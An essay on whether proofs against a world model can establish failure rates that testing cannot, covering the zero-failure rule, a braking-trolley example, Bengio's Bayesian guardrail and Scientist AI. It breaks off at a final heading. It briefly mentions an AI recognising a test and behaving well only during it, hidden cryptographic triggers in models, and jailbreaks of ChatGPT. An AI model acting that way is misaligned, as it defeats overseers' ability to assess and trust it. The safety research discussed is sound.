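# Can proof against a world model establish the extreme reliability that testing cannot?

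## What testing can show and what a proof against a world model claims

Safety engineers call a system ultra-reliable if its failure rate is below about one in ten million per hour of operation. Regulators and manufacturers ask for this where a computer fault can kill people. The customary figure for flight control on civil aircraft is one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites one in a trillion for some railway applications. A system may well be that reliable, and the service records of recent airliners support their makers' claims. But it is difficult to show this before a system has a service record.

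The two broad ways to try to show that a system is reliable are testing and mathematical proof. Testers run the system under realistic conditions and count failures, which works well for modest claims but not for extreme ones. A proof would show that the system cannot fail, or can fail only with some tiny probability. Since 2024, a group of AI researchers has argued for such proofs under the name guaranteed-safe AI. For an AI system that acts in the world, the proof has to start from a mathematical description of the world, and someone then has to show that the description is accurate enough.

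### How much failure-free running a claim needs

If a system fails each trial independently with the same probability p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with failure probability p would pass them all at most 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p, a result called the zero-failure rule. To claim a failure probability of at most one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

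At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which accounts for Littlewood's figures for protection systems, the systems that shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. A claim of one failure in a thousand demands (occasions when the system has to act) requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and a claim of one in ten thousand requires about 46,000. Tests this large are feasible, and engineers ran one of the larger size on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

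For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 10⁹ hours takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running copies in parallel shortens the test in proportion to their number, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years, and by then few people would still want the tested version.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that such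 systems cost so much that a test can rarely use more than ten copies.

Even after those waits, a test provides little assurance. Suppose the tester sets the pass mark so that a system that meets the requirement fails the test only 5% of the time. If the test ends at the first failure, a system ten times worse than required will pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that risk to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

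A confidence level answers a roundabout question, namely how surprising the record would be if the system were bad. A passenger would rather know the chance that the system gets through the next flight. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked that out in 1993 with Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts from a belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. Let failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and let the assessor begin by treating every value of λ as equally likely, which is one way to express having no prior knowledge. A run of t₀ hours without failure has probability e^(−λt₀). After such a run the assessor's belief about λ therefore has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), with most of its weight on low rates. The chance of surviving t more hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaged over the revised belief, it comes to

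t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. Its chance of failing on the next 10-hour flight is about 1 in 880. Reducing that chance to 10⁻⁹ would require about 10¹⁰ hours without failure, or roughly a million years, the same figure Butler and Finelli reached by a different method. An assessor who starts with good reason to think the system is excellent can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength then comes from that initial belief, which needs its own evidence.

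### Ways round the limit

Testers normally repair the faults they find, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to that improvement and extends it forward, so that testers can predict the repaired program's reliability without starting the count again. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from six programs. In the first, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to under 0.0008 after six. For a program that takes ten inputs a second, their requirement is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted curve, 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet it, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these calculations assume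 that a curve fitted where failures are common still holds where they are extremely rare.

Reliability growth probably slows so badly because faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. Littlewood points to data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. He considers another objection more serious for safety-critical software because it applies at any level of reliability. The last repair may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault could be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the repair, which leads back to the zero-failure rule.

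Engineers have also tried to apply a method from hardware to software. They build ultra-reliable hardware from ordinary components by running several in parallel, which works because separate units with separate power supplies fail more or less independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the versions vote on every output, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same execution is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Testers could check each version's failure rate and then calculate the probability of joint failure.

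Independence is also a claim about very rare events, though. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would most likely show no coincident failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would rate the system about 300 times more reliable than it is. Where failure rates are high enough to measure, the evidence goes against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

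This case has the same structure as the dispute over proof. A modest measurement, combined with an assumption about how things behave together, produced an estimate of extreme reliability. Checking the assumption by experiment would have taken as long as testing for that reliability directly.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service and that testers can feed much faster in the laboratory. Testing these systems takes less time because the statistics determine how many inputs are needed, and the hours depend on how fast testers can supply them. With a test time of a tenth of a second per input, and the same requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure on one copy is as follows.

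| Inputs received in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubted that this would help often. A flight-control system takes ten inputs a second or more, and its designers cannot slow it down. Slower systems usually do more computing on each input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. Someone must also decide whether each answer was right, which can easily take longer than producing it. Even for an AI system that gives one consequential answer a day, the entry for one input per day implies marking some 400 million answers.

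Every figure so far also assumes that the test resembles the use. Littlewood stresses that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that testers cannot measure it in one environment and calculate it for another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this a main objection to relying on tests for AI. Its example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, so that one might conclude it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (Under Littlewood and Strigini's starting belief, the probability of this is 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles.) That conclusion no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A sufficiently capable AI system might even recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. The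 long testing times above are therefore optimistic, because they assume that the environment does not change.

### What a proof against a world model claims

The 2024 paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gathers several earlier research programmes under one definition, in which guaranteed-safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that establishes how far the system meets the specification within the world model.

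A toy case shows how the parts fit together. A warehouse trolley runs along a straight track towards a wall, starting more than 2.5 metres away. The world model has three clauses:

- the trolley never moves faster than 2 metres per second;
- a sensor reports the exact distance to the wall ten times a second;
- the brakes, from the instant they engage, slow the trolley by at least 1 metre per second every second.

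The safety specification is that the trolley never touches the wall. The controller, the part whose safety is in question, engages the brakes at the first reading below 2.5 metres.

Between two readings the trolley covers at most 0.2 metres, so at least 2.3 metres remain when the brakes engage. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is at most 2 metres. The trolley therefore stops with at least 0.3 metres to spare. This proof covers every starting point and speed in the model, which is infinitely many cases, and requires no test runs.

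Now suppose oil on the floor weakens the brakes, so that they slow the trolley by only 0.8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance at full speed grows to 2.5 metres, and the trolley can hit the wall. The proof is still correct, but the third clause is now false. The proof is "relative to the world model", meaning it shows only that the trolley stops in time if all three clauses hold.

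Proofs can also establish probabilities. The second clause could be changed so that the sensor drops each reading with probability one in a thousand, independently of the others. One dropped reading makes the trolley travel another 0.2 metres before braking, and it still stops with 0.1 metres left. It would hit the wall only if the sensor dropped the first two readings below 2.5 metres, so the verifier can prove that the chance of a crash is at most one in a million per approach. This bound depends on the world model's assumption of independence, the same assumption that failed for the voting programs. If dust blinds the sensor for a second at a time, it drops several readings in a row and the bound is wrong.

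Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. A specification, a verifier and a world model together produce this guarantee. The specification should encode the level of risk that society is prepared to accept, ideally settled by collective deliberation. It could, for example, cap the number of accidents of a given size per year. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. If feasible, these effects should be "conservatively overapproximated", meaning that the model should allow for more than can really happen rather than less.

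Under the definition, the guarantee can be an absolute proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, such as the trolley's one in a million, or a weaker assurance, such as an estimate of an upper bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. On the paper's scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, strong guarantees begin at level 8. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof of zero probability as a special case, and level 10 adds that people can read and check the proof. Because the definition allows bounds on probability, the comparison with testing is fair. A developer can offer a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the kind of number an aviation regulator asks for, and the regulator can ask what supports it.

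Programmers have proved programs correct for decades without a model of the world. Their proofs relate a program's inputs to its outputs, showing, for example, that a program given a list returns the same list in order. But the harm from an AI system usually comes from what happens after the output leaves the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore distinguish specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes. Nobody can state or prove the second kind without a world model. "Never touch the wall" is a specification of the second kind, since the controller's only output is a command to the brakes.

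Realistic systems quickly require large models. The paper's example for a self-driving car would include the vehicle's other components, the road users in each scenario and their behaviour, the road layout, the weather, the time of day, and the preferences of the people involved. Experts would write some of the model and machine learning would supply the rest. Where its builders are uncertain, they can assign probabilities to rival models, or they can list possible behaviours without probabilities and require the proof to hold for every one. The paper suggests the second approach for human beings. Most ambitiously, the authors hope to derive models from physics, whose best theories they regard as completely accurate within certain domains.

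### Verification and validation

From here on, verification means showing, by proof or computation, that a system meets its specification within a given world model. Validation means showing that the world model is adequate to the real world for the purpose at hand. For the trolley, the calculation with 2.3 metres and 2 metres was verification. Validation would mean persuading a sceptical warehouse owner that the brakes always slow the trolley by at least 1 metre per second every second. Engineers do not always use the words this way. Butler and Finelli, for example, use "validation" for the whole process of establishing that a system is reliable enough.

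Specifications can be wrong as well. Littlewood points out that a formal specification for conventional software may fail to capture what the engineers wanted, so a program can satisfy it perfectly and still fail. The trolley's specification includes nothing about people standing between the trolley and the wall. The world model raises a separate problem, because its accuracy depends on facts about the surroundings, which can change after the proof is finished.

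Suppose the owner wants fewer than one crash in a billion hours, and the verifier has proved that there will be none in the model. The real crash rate then depends on how often the world departs from the model in a way that causes a crash. If the floor is oily for one hour in a million, and the trolley approaches the wall at full speed in that hour, the system crashes once in a million hours even though the proof is valid. To rely on the proof for the one-in-a-billion target, the owner needs reason to think that dangerous departures happen less than once in a billion hours. Watching the floor for long enough to establish this would take about 340,000 years, so the owner would need some other way to learn it.

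## The case that proof against a model avoids the limit

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI think the owner has other ways to learn it. In their view, most of the support for a world model can come from evidence that people already have or can gather much faster than by watching one floor, and a proof against that model can then establish the extreme reliability that testing cannot.

### Every input, however rare

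The zero-failure rule applies because testers see only a sample of the situations a system can meet, and a proof does not depend on sampling. Suppose a program fails on only one value of a 64-bit input. Trying every value at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. If the program is simple enough, a verifier can find the fault much faster by analyzing whole ranges of values at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could build a secret trigger into an AI model and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Those users were searching for inputs that worked, so it hardly mattered how rarely those inputs came up in ordinary use. A proof covers rare and common inputs alike, so attackers and changing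 habits cannot weaken it as long as they stay within what the world model allows. Confidence in the world model itself has to come from something other than the proof.

### Evidence from all of science

Butler and Finelli's waiting times apply when the only evidence about a product is its own record. Far more evidence supports the formula for the trolley's stopping distance, v²/2a. Physicists and engineers have checked mechanics in countless settings over three centuries, and nobody repeats that work for each new trolley. To the extent that a world model consists of such laws, there is already more evidence for it than any test programme could produce.

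Not every world model consists of such laws. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if built successfully.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
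| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | Nothing; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A causal model records what causes what, so a user can ask what an action would lead to. A proof that the controller never releases the brakes once it has engaged them might meet Level 5, the strictest level, because it depends only on the program and on a computer that runs it correctly. A proof that the trolley never touches the wall could not meet Level 5, because in some possible worlds the brakes don't work.

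Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, and the authors think this approach can reach Level 4 or 5. They expect that modelling surroundings that include people, economies or ecosystems will require machine learning. Probabilistic programs written by a language model might reach Level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

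Level 4 depends on a sound abstraction. Nobody can simulate every atom in the warehouse, so the verifier needs a simpler model and a proof that it leaves out no dangerous behaviour. Each state of the detailed model corresponds to one or more states of the simple one. The abstraction is sound if the simple model allows every step the detailed model can take, between the corresponding states. Anything the verifier proves impossible in the simple model is then impossible in the detailed one too. For example, if the simple model divides the track into 10-centimetre cells and the trolley covers at most 20 centimetres between sensor readings, a model that lets the trolley advance up to two cells per reading is sound. A model that lets it advance only one cell is not, and the verifier could use it to prove that the trolley stops in time when it doesn't.

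Modellers can stack these steps, much as science treats fluids as made of molecules, molecules of atoms, and atoms of elementary particles. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to build machines the same way, starting from sensors, memory devices and processors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications. The proofs need to cover the hardware's physical properties because attackers have already exploited them to break into formally verified systems.

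The laws of physics are at the bottom of the stack. Dalrymple and colleagues base their confidence in these laws on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argued in 2021 that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. Although physics as a whole is unfinished, on Carroll's account the energies at which a modern field theory applies can be worked out from the theory itself, and experiments have already covered the energies that matter in biology, chemistry and technology. The unsolved problem of quantum gravity makes no difference to a trolley or a computer chip. The specification can then also require that the system never take anything outside the domain where the theories hold.

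If Carroll is right, the limit doesn't apply to this part of the model, because confidence in it doesn't depend on how long any trolley has run. But the same physical laws hold on oily and dry floors. If the grip of the wheels limits the braking, the trolley slows at a rate of μg, where μ measures the grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The trolley's model then holds only if μ is at least about 0.10, and oil lowers it to about 0.08. Physical law supplies the formula but not the value of μ, which depends on the particular floor and its condition that day. A proof from physical law alone would have to hold for every value of μ, and no such proof exists for this trolley. The proponents worry more about computation, and name the "immense computational complexity" of producing and verifying such models as one of the main challenges.

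### One model for many systems

A model of the floors built for one trolley can at least be reused for the next. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that thorough testing is expensive and that developers would presumably have to pay for it again with each new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners. With some guaranteed-safe approaches, developers would pay most of the cost only once. Their argument is about specifications and verification methods, but it extends naturally to the world model.

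Sharing a model could also shorten the wait for enough data. Suppose 100,000 trolleys of many makes run on the same kind of floor and record how well their brakes grip. Together they log nearly 900 million hours a year. If none records a loss of grip, in about three and a half years they will have logged three billion hours, enough for a one-in-a-billion claim at 95% confidence. Cautious testers of a complete product restart the count after every repair, but new trolley software would not restart this one, because the floor's grip does not depend on the software.

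This is probably the most underrated part of the proponents' case, but it works only for facts that are independent of the system. A more capable controller may send trolleys where the old one never sent them, and people may behave differently around it, as drivers might around self-driving cars. Sharing a model also concentrates the risk, because a mistake in it undermines every guarantee that relies on it.

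### Keeping every theory that the data leave plausible

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately by saying that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. For instance, if the model may be wrong with some small probability at each step, the verifier can lower the guaranteed probability of safety to account for that.

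Yoshua Bengio has worked out a detailed version of this reply. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the member who correctly foresees harm may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member forecasts, the true probability cannot exceed it. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method gives each one a weight, called its posterior, which combines how plausible the theory was before the data were seen with how well it predicted them.

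The method then ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P be the weight that the true theory had before any data, and δ the chance of error that the designer accepts. If α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action under consideration,

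true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory still kept.

The proof works because data generated by the true theory are seldom strong evidence against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δP, which is enough to keep it on the list. A guardrail, a check that blocks an action when the estimated risk is too high, can then use the right-hand side as its risk estimate.

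Suppose four theories about the warehouse remain, and α is 0.5%.

| Theory of the floor | Weight | Chance of a crash on the next approach | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1 in a billion | Yes |
| Dusty | 9% | 1 in a million | Yes |
| Damp | 0.99% | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| Oily | 0.01% | 9 in 10 | No |

The guardrail estimates the risk at 1 in 100, although the weighted average is only about 1 in 5,300. If the highest risk the owner accepts is below 1 in 100, the trolley does not move.

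The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start with a weight above zero, and that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It does not assume that observations are independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees. A simpler version does assume independence, and shows that the guardrail's estimate is high enough after some finite amount of data, but doesn't give the amount. Nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, so the designer has to guess how small α must be. If the true theory is missing from the list, independent data will favour the theories closest to it, but a theory can be close to the truth on ordinary data and badly wrong about rare harm.

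Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever's payout depended on a hidden pattern, and a payout above a certain threshold blew up the machine and ended the game. The true theory was one of 1,024 with equal starting weights, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. Across 10,000 games, guardrails with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories. They list overcaution first among their open problems.

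How quickly data can remove a false alarm depends on what the rival theory predicts. For independent data, the paper says that each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory, on average, by the relative entropy, which is the average of ln(P_true / P_rival) over outcomes drawn from the true theory. Suppose the brakes meet the trolley's model exactly, while a rival theory holds that they always slow the trolley by only 0.8 metres per second every second. From full speed, the true theory predicts a stop in 2 metres and the rival in 2.5. If measurements scatter by about 10 centimetres, the relative entropy is 0.5² / (2 × 0.1²) = 12.5, so a typical stop multiplies the odds by e^12.5, or about 270,000, and two or three stops are enough to rule out the rival.

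Under a rival theory, the brakes are fine except that oil causes a crash in one hour in a billion. This theory makes the same predictions as the true theory for every ordinary hour, and an hour without a crash raises the log-odds of the true theory over the rival by only about 10⁻⁹. With equal starting weights and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.025, and the rival stays on the list for about 3.7 billion uneventful hours, compared with the three billion that the zero-failure rule requires.

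Bengio's method is therefore far better than plain testing against errors that show up in everyday behaviour, but no better against errors that show up only in the disaster itself. It still fails safely in the second case, because the rival theory stays on the list and the guardrail keeps blocking the trolley. An owner who wants the trolley to move would have to give the rival theory a very low weight at the start, and justify that weight with something other than the trolley's running record.

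### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The 2024 bound also requires calculating the weights, which usually can't be done exactly. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate them, and they ask how to stop the supervised agent from finding loopholes in the estimates. The network might also develop aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) addresses this danger with a design called Scientist AI, which makes predictions but is not an agent. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires affordances (ways of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat all three as matters of degree and propose to pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and goals.

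*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave a formal argument for the design. Its Predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed that the floor is dry" from "the floor is dry", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. To cause a catastrophe that needs many steps, a Predictor would have to understate the danger in many answers that fit together. The paper argues that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours them.

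Their theorem states that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of possible Predictors, at any level of training error, that are dangerous before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a trillion for R and a thousand for C, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The authors argue that R and C are small, and the case for a low probability depends on those arguments.

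The theorem covers hidden aims, not the accuracy of the world model. Its guarantee is relative to the posterior, meaning what the starting beliefs and the data support. The authors treat whether the data contain enough to recognise the relevant hazards as a separate question. A Predictor with no data on oily floors could be honest about the trolley and still be wrong. The authors also assume that the causal laws that held in the past will continue to hold. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, acknowledges that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore combines Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

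### Assumptions in the open

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to people who doubt that any model can be accurate enough. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids assumptions, since testers assume that test conditions resemble those in actual use. When assumptions are explicit, regulators can dispute them and engineers can check them while the system runs.

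But making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more probable. The assumption about the trolley's brakes is explicit, and it may still fail once in a million hours. Methods also differ in how much they assume. If a steel chain holds the trolley half a metre short of the wall, the owner only needs to know that the chain will not break, and can ignore the sensor, the brakes and the floor. A proponent could fairly reply that the case for the chain also relies on a world model, a very small one with a one-line proof. The argument seems most useful as a reason to prefer designs whose safety follows from a few well-supported facts. It does not show that the facts behind any particular proof are certain enough for a one-in-a-billion claim.

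Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. That is plausible if "ensure" means establish in advance. But the system may still be safe even without that assurance, as the record of recent airliners suggests.

### What a dangerous AI would prove

The proponents' other general reply is that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out with high reliability, which it could hardly do without predicting the world well. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

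Suppose an AI's plan has 1,000 steps, every step must succeed, and the plan works 99% of the time. Each step then fails about once in 100,000 attempts, which is 10,000 times the failure rate of one in a billion. The AI's model may not need to be accurate enough to achieve even that, because the AI can watch what happens and correct its course. The AI also needs to predict only the route it has chosen, whereas a proof has to cover everything the system might do. If people cannot inspect the model inside the AI, it is at Level 1 for a verifier's purposes.

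The argument works better for the more modest goal of blocking plans that reliably end in catastrophe. Such plans have a high probability of harm, so a guardrail doesn't need a precise estimate to catch them. If it evaluates each plan as a whole and blocks any with an estimated risk above one in a thousand, it will stop a plan that is 99% likely to cause harm even if its estimate is a hundred times too low. Models good enough to make such plans might therefore be good enough to help prevent them, provided that the defenders have models comparable to the AI's. They would not be enough to show that accidents happen less than once in a billion hours, because an accident can happen without any person or machine having predicted it.

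## The case that the limit returns when the model is validated

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept that a proof can rule out failures inside a model. They object that something the model excludes may happen in the real world, and that the chance of this limits how much assurance the proof provides.

The argument needs only elementary probability. Let A stand for everything the proof takes for granted. For the trolley, A includes the claims that the brakes grip, that the sensor reports the right distance and that the computer runs the controller as written. The trolley can crash while A holds or while A is false, so

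P(failure) = P(failure if A holds) × P(A holds) + P(failure if A is false) × P(A is false).

No probability exceeds one, which gives a simpler bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if A holds) + P(A is false).

P(A holds) is called the assumption coverage, a term the computer scientist David Powell introduced in 1992. Powell worked on computers that keep running when some of their parts break. Designers of these computers assume that parts fail only in certain ways, such as by going silent, and Powell asked how likely that assumption was to hold. Littlewood and Strigini applied the same reasoning to proofs about software.

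A perfect proof reduces P(failure if A holds) to zero but has no effect on P(A is false). An owner who relies on this inequality for a one-in-a-billion claim therefore has to show that the chance of A being false is below one in a billion. A is usually a long list of assumptions. If it contains 50, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 0.5%.

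Andrew Dickson, who published a critique of guaranteed-safe AI in 2024, gives an example from space flight. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the software, but not the descent or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

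The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping version of the argument in 1988. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, so they need observation and experiment to learn what it will do. He concluded that proof could not guarantee a program's performance even in principle. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product itself.

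Fetzer's argument shows that P(A is false) is above zero, but not how far above. For the computer, that probability may be very small, because people run the same processors in enormous numbers and would notice frequent errors in ordinary instructions. A world model also describes floors, weather and people, for which nobody has a comparable record. How much the missing record matters depends on how accurate the description has to be, and the proponents have published a formula for the required accuracy.

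### The accuracy that a long guarantee needs

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that covers n steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε on each step. If a system provably meets the specification in the model, they write, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

On each step, the world behaves as the model allows with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened on earlier steps. If it does so on all n steps, the proof applies and the system is safe, so the probability of safety is at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of an error depends on earlier steps, and ε is only its overall average on each step, adding up the risks still gives at least 1 − nε, which is almost the same when nε is small. The owner can also solve the formula for ε to find how much doubt about the model is acceptable for a given guarantee.

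Suppose the trolley's mission lasts a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten sensor readings a second, and the owner wants a 99.9% chance of completing it without a crash. Solving (1 − ε)^1,000,000 = 0.999 gives an ε of about 10⁻⁹, so the model can be wrong at most about once in a billion steps.

To show this by counting, the owner would need about 3 × 10⁹ steps, or 3,000 missions, in which nothing happens that the model excludes, according to the zero-failure rule. The owner could instead ignore the model and run the trolley for about 3,000 missions without a crash, which would show directly that at most one mission in 1,000 ends in a crash. The proof therefore saves no time.

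The match doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If each mission has n steps and the owner will accept a chance F of failure per mission, ε has to be about F/n. Showing that by counting takes 3/ε steps, which is 3n/F. That many steps takes 3/F missions, the same number that direct testing needs.

| Accepted chance of failure per million-step mission | Largest ε allowed | Clean missions needed, with or without the proof | Time with one trolley |
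|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 | 11 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 3,000 | 9.5 years |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² | 3 million | 9,500 years |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 billion | 9.5 million years |

If anything, the comparison understates how hard it is to validate the model. A crash is hard to miss, but to count clean steps the tester has to notice every departure from the model, including harmless ones. A patch of floor slightly more slippery than the model allows ends a clean run even if the trolley stops in time, so a perfectly safe trolley could pass the direct test while its model fails.

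Dickson also expects that guarantees about the physical world will hold only for short periods. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that short guarantees could still be very useful. She suggests that operators could run a system for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it for another period. With an ε of 10⁻⁹, the trolley's guarantee for a single hour is better than 99.99%. But over a year of continuous running, or 8,760 hours, the chance of avoiding a model error is about 73%, the same as if one proof covered the whole year. Short periods reduce the risk only if the operators learn something that makes ε smaller at the start of each one, such as the state of the floor that morning.

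### Harmless errors, shared data and other evidence

The two tests are equal only if every model error causes a failure, the data come from this one system, and counting is the only evidence, but none of these conditions has to hold.

Most model errors are probably harmless. If a share h of departures from the model lead to a crash, the chance of a crash over n steps is at most about nεh. If h is one in 1,000, the owner who wants 99.9% reliability over a million steps can allow an ε of 10⁻⁶, and three clean missions are enough to show that ε is no higher.

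But the owner also has to know h. To show by counting that at most one departure in 1,000 causes a crash, the owner needs about 3,000 departures without a crash. If departures happen once in a million steps, 3,000 of them take three billion steps, which is 3,000 missions again. The owner saves time only by producing departures on purpose, for example by pouring oil on a test track and stopping the trolley 3,000 times, which might take a few weeks. These tests cover only the departures that somebody has thought of, and they assume that the oil on the track resembles the oil that people spill in warehouses.

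Sharing data across a fleet also speeds up validation, although runs by different trolleys on the same dry morning are hardly independent trials. But a fleet of identical trolleys would speed up direct testing by the same factor, so the proof has an advantage over testing only when the data remain valid after a change to the design or software.

The remaining way around the limit is to use evidence other than failure counts. Suppose the owner measures 100 stops, and the trolley slows on average by 1.5 metres per second every second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model requires only 1, which is ten standard deviations below the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the chance that a stop falls below 1 is less than 10⁻²³, so 100 measurements appear to support a claim that counting failures never could.

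But the normal curve describes the ordinary variation between stops on a clean floor. An oil spill is a separate cause of weak braking, and the 100 stops may contain no trace of it. The owner has replaced an assumption about the brakes with an assumption about a curve, and the curve also covers only some conditions. To justify the tiny figure, the owner needs to understand the floor well enough to explain why nothing else can weaken the brakes.

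### Moving the problem

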